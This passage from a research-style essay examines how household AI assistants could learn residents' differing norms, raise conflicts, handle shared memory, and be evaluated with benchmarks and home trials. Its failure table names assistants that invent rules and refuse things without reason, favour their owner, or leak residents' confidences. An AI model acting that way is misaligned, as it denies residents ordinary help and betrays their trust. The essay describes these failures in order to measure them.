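A filter can't correct a wrong label. If an assistant in Ana's home stored 50 memories a week with the same accuracy, about two would get the wrong label. Some of those mistakes would only hide something harmless, but others would reveal one resident's secret to the others.

In this system, "public" means visible to every user, which doesn't suit a home. Ana and Ben may be planning a surprise for Carmen's birthday, and they need a memory that two of the three can see. Johnson and colleagues suggest limiting public memories to groups of users in future work. One way is to give each memory *m* a list of people $A_m$ who may know it. When the assistant speaks to a group *G*, it may use the memory only if everyone present is on the list:

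$$G\subseteq A_m$$

If Carmen walks into the kitchen, the birthday becomes unavailable until she leaves.

In AIM, only the user who created a memory can change or delete it, and any user can create a public memory that is false. Ben could therefore falsely tell the assistant, "We've agreed that pans can soak," and nobody else could delete that memory. A household assistant should confirm a house rule with everyone it names and let any of them reopen it.

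The assistant's own observations are harder to assign to one resident. If it notices Ana sighing at Ben's pan, neither of them has told it anything, and either might object to the other reading its record of the sigh. The assistant could use the sigh to update its estimate of the norm and then delete the record.

Once the residents answer, the assistant should store their answer with its limits. The stored rule might read, "Pans left after dinner soak overnight, and I wash them at seven. This applies only on weekdays and not to the cast-iron pan. Ana, Ben and Carmen agreed. I should ask again in three months or when someone moves in." The assistant should keep Carmen's reason, that she sleeps badly, in its memory for her and not in the shared rule.

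### When a robot should ask

Recent research on robots that ask for help mostly concerns one person and one task. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot exploring an area may get stuck or make slow progress. It learns to estimate how well it would do alone and with help, and asks only when help is likely to be worthwhile. It also accounts for the human operator's skill.

The same comparison works at home if the assistant considers who can answer each question. Ben can explain why he leaves pans to soak, but only Carmen knows whether the noise wakes her. The robot's estimates leave out the embarrassment a question can cause by revealing something about a resident, which isn't a risk when a trapped robot asks for a push.

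The prompts in *PACT* (2026) set a daily budget of questions and tell the model to ask only when its guesses about a person's intent conflict or give it nothing reliable to act on. A budget would stop an assistant from raising ten small conflicts in one evening, even if each was just worth raising on its own. But the question in those prompts is "What is your true intent?" In a shared home, the guesses may conflict because they describe two people, and neither person's intent is the whole household's.

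The assistant also has to identify the conflict correctly. *PACE* (2026), which tests whether assistants spot hidden conflicts in a request, passes an answer only if it makes the right decision and gives the right reason. This standard suits households, because an assistant that told Ana and Ben they disagreed about hygiene, when they disagreed about noise, would start a second argument. However, *PACE* also requires a clear choice between going ahead and refusing or warning, so an assistant that asked Ana and Ben to decide might fail even though asking was the right response.

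Some disagreements don't need a conversation between residents. Mirsky and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, while conflicting interests may call for negotiation. If Ana thinks soaking ruins the new pan and Ben thinks it doesn't, the assistant can look up the manufacturer's advice.

### Robots as mediators

If Ana and Ben do start to negotiate, the assistant could stay and help. Civit, Stower and colleagues (2024), in *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, list nine things a robot might do when two users want different things. It could:

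- wait for them to agree;
- choose at random;
- follow an expert;
- offer an alternative;
- follow the weightiest preference;
- alternate between preferences in proportion to their weight;
- use an optimisation method;
- talk to one user to refine their preferences;
- talk to everyone to reach an agreement.

They also propose four levels of explanation: the robot can give no reason, explain its decision without mentioning anyone else, reveal that another user disagrees, or reveal that user's reason for disagreeing.

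In their example, a user asks for a soft drink after a nutritionist has told the robot that the user should have less sugar. The robot might explain the advice and offer water, then tell the nutritionist that the user accepted the water but didn't seem happy. That could lead to a compromise, but it also tells the nutritionist how the user feels, and the robot should ask the user first. The proposal includes no experiment. Civit and colleagues have since turned the idea of weighing preferences into their system for comparing people's reasons, but the idea of talking to everyone remains untested.

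In a 2015 experiment by Jung, Martelaro and Hinds, a robot controlled by a hidden person stepped in when conflict arose during a team exercise for students. According to *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026), this made the students more aware of the conflict, which groups tend to suppress. Greater awareness would help Ana if she were losing out without realizing it, but would do harm if she and Ben had sensibly let the matter drop.

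In *Social Mediation through Robots*, Weisswange, Javed and colleagues (2024) found 89 designs for robots that try to improve how people interact. Only seven dealt with verbal conflicts or clashes of opinion, and three with conflicts over resources. In one study, young children quarrelling over toys reached more constructive solutions when a robot stepped in than when it didn't. In another, couples discussed a real disagreement while sitting on robotic chairs that turned them towards each other, which made the conflict feel less intense to them. The same chairs had no significant effect on strangers.

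Whether people accept such a robot seems to depend on its role. Weisswange and colleagues suggest that a robot may seem more neutral than a person, and that people may tolerate it in private spaces where they wouldn't want a human mediator. But they report that participants disliked robots that regulated or judged them. A robot may also seem to favor the group member who owns it, and at Ana's everyone knows who set it up. Most of the user studies took place in laboratories, often with unrelated students standing in for established groups, and few followed the effects over time.

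In a more recent text-chat experiment, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 Americans each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball shirt, and GPT-4o played the buyer. A mediator based on GPT-5 joined some of the disputes, an untrained person joined others, and the rest had no mediator. After the AI mediator's messages, negative emotion in the sellers' replies fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators had no significant effect. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

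Calmer messages didn't clearly lead to more agreements. The seller or buyer walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, and these differences could easily be due to chance. If talking settled the dispute over the pans only as often as it did with the AI mediator, the expected saving would drop from 24 to 21, so the assistant should still raise the pans. But strangers who have left each other bad reviews are a poor guide to how a couple would behave, and the participants knew the shirt wasn't theirs.

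The AI mediator could also see how much each side cared about each issue, which helps in finding trade-offs. At home, a suggestion based on this information may reveal it to the other resident. If the assistant proposes that Ben wash his pans and Ana turn down the heating, Ana learns that Ben has been too warm all winter. The assistant should ask Ben before proposing this trade.

An assistant that mediates also has to notice when it should stop, and text alone may not show this. Hale and Gratch had a language model rate the emotion in the messages, then compared a sample of its ratings with people's. The ratings correlated moderately for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03). Few of the sellers probably had much to fear, so this is a weak test. Even so, an assistant shouldn't take a calm, agreeable reply from Carmen as proof that she feels free to refuse.

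## Testing an assistant in a shared home

After two months, nobody at Ana's has complained about the assistant. It may be doing well, or Carmen may have given up on asking for quiet. A fair test therefore can't rely on complaints. The assistant succeeds if it does four things:

- It learns norms nobody told it, such as waiting for Carmen before serving dinner.
- It credits each norm to the people who hold it, so that the rule about pans stays Ana's.
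- It notices when residents' norms differ.
- It raises the conflicts residents would want to hear about and leaves the rest alone.

### Six simulated weeks

*LUDIUS*, published in November 2026, is probably the most thorough test so far of a household robot's social judgment. A model controls a robot in a simulated house through 750 scored episodes, with 210 unscored ones for background. The episodes are divided into six separate weeks. Three weeks have 150 scored episodes each and follow the ordinary homes of an older married couple called Margaret and Arthur, an engaged couple, and two roommates. The other three have 100 each and cover requests that affect several people, safety, and the customs of a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year.

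An episode usually lasts two to four simulated minutes. The robot sees a panoramic picture, hears what residents say, and can talk, fetch things or operate devices. Another language model plays the residents, mostly choosing from reactions written in advance.

A program checks the outcome of each episode where possible. When Margaret asks for "my usual bowl", the robot passes only if she ends up holding the blue one, because earlier in the week she called that bowl hers and Arthur called the green one his. When the outcome depends on what the robot said, a language model checks its words against a checklist. The program alone scored 272 of the 450 episodes in the ordinary homes. The language model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 46 of 50 sampled checklist items.

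The table gives the percentage of episodes passed by nine of the 13 models tested. The other four, all with downloadable weights, passed between 27% and 51% overall.

| Model | All episodes | Requests affecting several people | Family customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5 | 77 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0 | 71 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3 | 71 | 82 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1 | 63 | 87 |
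| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0 | 65 | 77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9 | 62 | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3 | 56 | 72 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.5 | 42 | 62 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 24.3 | 13 | 37 |

Every model did worst on requests that affect several people, and poor judgment explains only part of this. The language model also judged whether the robot had tried to respond appropriately, even if it failed to carry out the response. GPT-6 Astra tried to respond appropriately in 90 of these 100 episodes but passed only 77, so at least 13 of its 23 failures came after it had chosen an appropriate response.

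The software around a model also has a large effect on performance. In the ordinary homes, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46% of episodes with a bare interface and 80% once the researchers had added better tools, a searchable memory and a fuller prompt. A team should therefore test its complete assistant, not just the model.

The best models from six developers averaged 87.4% on remembering people's preferences and routines, but only 66.1% on reasoning about what others know or believe. In one example of such reasoning, a resident gets rid of a rotten apple while a second resident is out, and the second resident later asks for it. The robot has to realise that the second resident doesn't know the apple is gone. At Ana's, the assistant needs the same skill to work out that Ben may not know she minds about the pans.

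*LUDIUS* also comes close to testing whether a robot raises conflicts. Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is, and then Arthur asks for it. To pass, the robot must leave the notebook in place, explain the conflict and offer an alternative, such as letting Arthur read it there. This tests a skill that includes both persuading people and settling conflicts. The average pass rate for that skill was one of the three lowest, all between 63% and 68%.

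The expected answers sometimes reveal more personal information than some homes would like. When one resident wants the living room cooled, the robot is supposed to say that the other resident has a cold. That is probably harmless, but a robot that does this might also tell Ben why Carmen sleeps badly. In other episodes, though, a robot fails if it gives away a secret.

### Rules the robot already knows

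*LUDIUS* gives the robot the house rules in its prompt, which is its weakest part as a test for a home like Ana's. The researchers did check that models were following these rules rather than custom. They ran seven models on 11 episodes with the rules reversed, so that, for instance, the family served children before elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original rule, it also passed under the reversed one. In the remaining case, Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory.

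This is strong evidence that current models obey stated house rules, even odd ones. But an assistant could match this result and still serve the soup before Carmen sits down, because nobody has told it to wait.

The robot does have to learn some routines by watching. If a resident has had wine after ten on several evenings and asks for something to drink at that hour, the robot should bring wine, but this routine is a habit rather than a norm.

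Two other features make the simulated weeks easier than real ones. Each episode has a single appropriate outcome, which works for Margaret's bowl but not for pans that Ana wants washed and Ben wants left. Every episode also starts from a record that shows the robot behaving correctly all week, whatever it actually did. This keeps the models comparable, but an assistant that misreads the household on Monday never has to deal with the consequences later in the week.

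### Remembering what a group has said

An assistant in a shared home also has to use what several people have told it over months. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,395 questions based on 50 real Chinese group chats in which an assistant had taken part. The chats contain 80,299 messages. Of the questions, 1,374 ask what the group said and 1,021 ask for help that depends on it.

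In one chat, nine people plan to leave on a trip on 1 May, then move the departure to 30 April. One of them would like a window seat. Someone later asks the assistant to post a reminder about booking tickets. A good reply uses the new date, counts all nine travellers and mentions the window seat. A reply loses marks if it gives the old date.

Hu and colleagues compared 14 set-ups. Some models read the whole conversation, while others used search or a memory system that stores notes. The table shows five of the set-ups, scored out of 1.

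| Set-up | Recall | Help from one memory | Help from several | Help when memories conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, whole chat | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, whole chat | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, whole chat | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, keyword search | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, EverMemOS notes | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

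With EverMemOS, a system that condenses a conversation into layers of notes, GPT-5.6 Terra recalled more than when it read the whole chat, but gave much worse help. To find out why, Hu and colleagues examined 497 facts that appeared in both recall questions and requests for help. When a memory system recalled a fact but didn't use it to help, the fact was in the model's context for the request 64% of the time. In the other cases, the search had missed the fact, often because the request didn't mention it.

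The same thing could easily happen in a home. An assistant might correctly answer that noise bothers Carmen, then start the dishwasher beside her bedroom at eleven at night because Ben asked for clean plates. Asking the assistant about the residents would not reveal this problem, so a test has to check what the assistant does.

The conflicts in these chats also differ from Ana and Ben's because each arose when a newer statement replaced an older one, and the assistant had to notice the change. Ana's and Ben's views of the pans are both current, so an assistant that always trusted the latest message would side with whoever spoke last.

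### Does any test combine the two?

No published test seems to require an assistant to learn unstated norms from residents who disagree about them, and then to act.

Tests that hide a norm from the model usually apply the same norm to everyone. This is true of the café in Li and colleagues' NormGym, Zhao and colleagues' household scenes, and the group chats of Jacniacki and Bilski, who acknowledge that real norms may conflict or bind only some members. It is also true of the 38 chats in a later paper, *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026). Each chat demonstrates a norm two or three times, and the model then writes one message. Eight models followed the norm in 33% of chats on average, and in 46% when the prompt mentioned that there might be a repeated local pattern. This hint is worth trying because it adds only one sentence to the prompt, though it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 37%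 to 84% and barely helped GPT-5.5.

Tests in which people do conflict leave the model little to discover. *RobotValues* contains household scenes in which people's values clash, but the model doesn't learn about those people by living with them. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models conflicting requests from office workers, along with each worker's level of authority. Even leading models often failed to follow the stated priorities. An assistant in a home wouldn't have a ranking to follow.

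*Illusion of Alignment* (2026) looks for disagreements that people haven't voiced. It has models question the participants in a discussion about what they left implicit, and tells the models not to ask about anything openly debated. An assistant could use such questions in private conversations with residents, but the paper tests dialogue, not rules that people pick up by living together.

The closest match to a shared-home test is *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026), a set of chats written for 43 invented groups, some of them families. Every group has at least one norm that some members don't accept. Most facts in the chats show only through complaints, behaviour or a change of subject. Memory systems store the chats and then answer questions about them. For example, one group has a norm of raising problems in the group before contacting the council, and the system has to say whether that norm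 applies to everyone.

On 54 questions of that kind, four widely available memory systems scored between 20% and 44%, compared with 59% when GPT-4o mini, the model answering the questions, read the whole conversation. On questions about who had expressed a view, the memory systems scored 25% to 46%. Storing each fact under the person it concerned, instead of the person who mentioned it, raised the score to 78%. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a newer one would probably do better, but Owolabi found that stronger models didn't make up for the information the memory systems had lost.

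The assistant can still tell from the questions which norm is involved, and can guess that somebody may not accept it. But no one at Ana's will ask the assistant whether the rule about pans applies to everyone. The assistant also never has to act or decide whether to speak up in the test.

*LUDIUS* could probably provide the missing test with fairly small changes. Its developers could remove the house rules from the prompt, give Margaret and Arthur different rules, and have each react only when the robot or the other resident breaks a rule they hold. Scoring would take more work because some episodes would no longer have a single right outcome.

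### A trial in real homes

Simulated residents react as someone wrote them to, so a team would also need to test its assistant with real residents. Researchers already leave robots in homes long enough for such a test. In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), participants used a robot for guided therapy exercises for six weeks while the system recorded their use and any changes to its settings. In *ELLA* (2026), parents kept a daily diary for eight days. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) compared a week of logs with what families said in interviews afterwards. A trial of household norms could combine these methods over about six weeks.

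Before the assistant arrives, a researcher would interview each resident alone about perhaps 30 situations, object by object, as Wood and Beck did in their living room. For a pan left overnight, the researcher might ask whether the resident would mind, whether the others owe it to them to wash it, and what they think the others would say. The answers would separate preferences from norms, and might reveal that everyone leaves the thermostat low because they think the others prefer it. Each resident would also say which subjects they want the assistant to raise and which it should leave alone. The assistant would never see these answers.

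These interviews could change what they are meant to measure, because Ben may start washing his pans once somebody has asked about them. The team could save a random half of the situations for a second interview after the observation period. If the assistant did much better on the situations already discussed, the interviews may have made the residents' norms easier to see.

For the first two weeks, the assistant would only watch, within limits that every resident had agreed to separately. It would then state, for each resident and each situation, the probability that this person would object. The team should lock these predictions away before comparing them with the interviews, and compare them with three other sets:

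- predictions from the same model with no evidence from this home;
- one shared prediction for the whole household;
- the residents' own predictions about one another.

If the assistant predicted no better than the model that had never seen the home, it would have learned nothing useful in two weeks. A team without a robot could end the test here, since software with a few sensors can make predictions.

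During the remaining four weeks, the assistant would act and log each time it chose between residents' wishes without telling them. The log can't include conflicts the assistant never noticed, so the team should add a random sample of its ordinary actions. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) had families review video clips their robot had captured. In this test, each resident would first go through the entries alone and mark whether the assistant was right to stay silent. The residents would then discuss only the entries that all of them were willing to share.

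Every resident should be able to pause the assistant or leave the trial without giving the others a reason. If someone seems afraid of another resident during the private interview, the team shouldn't install the assistant.

### What to measure

The predictions need a separate score for each resident. A common choice is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability *p* and what the resident said, where *y* is 1 if they would object and 0 if they wouldn't:

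$$B_r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{ri}-y_{ri})^2$$

A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In an invented example, the assistant scores 0.08 for Ana, 0.10 for Ben and 0.30 for Carmen. The average of 0.16 is better than 0.25, but Carmen's score is worse than if the assistant had answered 50% every time. The team should therefore report the score of the worst-served resident in each home, and how often each resident got their last choice.

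The false-norm rate is the share of the norms the assistant lists that no resident recognises. The team should count norms credited to the wrong person separately, because those may be real.

Suppose the interviews at Ana's reveal nine differences between the residents, four of which they would want the assistant to raise. If the assistant raises three of those four and two others, it has missed one conflict in four, and two of the five it raised were needless. The two figures need to be read together, because an assistant that never said anything would raise no needless conflicts but miss all four. When residents disagree about whether the assistant should have raised a conflict, it seems fairest to count it as missed if the person who lost out would have wanted to know.

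Breaches of privacy and safety shouldn't go into any average. Detecting them also takes more homes than most teams can afford. If one home in seven would suffer a serious breach, a trial of 20 homes would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. Earlier field studies mostly recruited families who got along, so a trial should also include shared flats. It should pay each resident separately, so that the person who likes gadgets doesn't volunteer everyone else.

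| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| It treats the household as one person | Its predictions for all residents are nearly the same |
| It favours whoever set it up | That person rarely gets their last choice |
| It credits norms to the wrong person | Its errors rise when residents swap chores |
| It invents norms | It refuses or avoids things, and nobody can say why |
| It knows a norm but doesn't apply it | It answers questions about Carmen's sleep correctly and still makes noise at night |
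| It raises too much | Residents dismiss its questions or mute it |
| It reveals confidences | A resident mentions something that another told only the assistant |
| It mistakes its own routine for a norm | It grows more certain after taking over a chore |

In the last case, interviews at the end of the trial could mislead the team, because residents may have come to accept a routine the assistant started. If the assistant has soaked the pans every night for a month, even Ana may say that's how the household does it. The team could switch the assistant off for the final three days and see what each resident does with a dirty pan.
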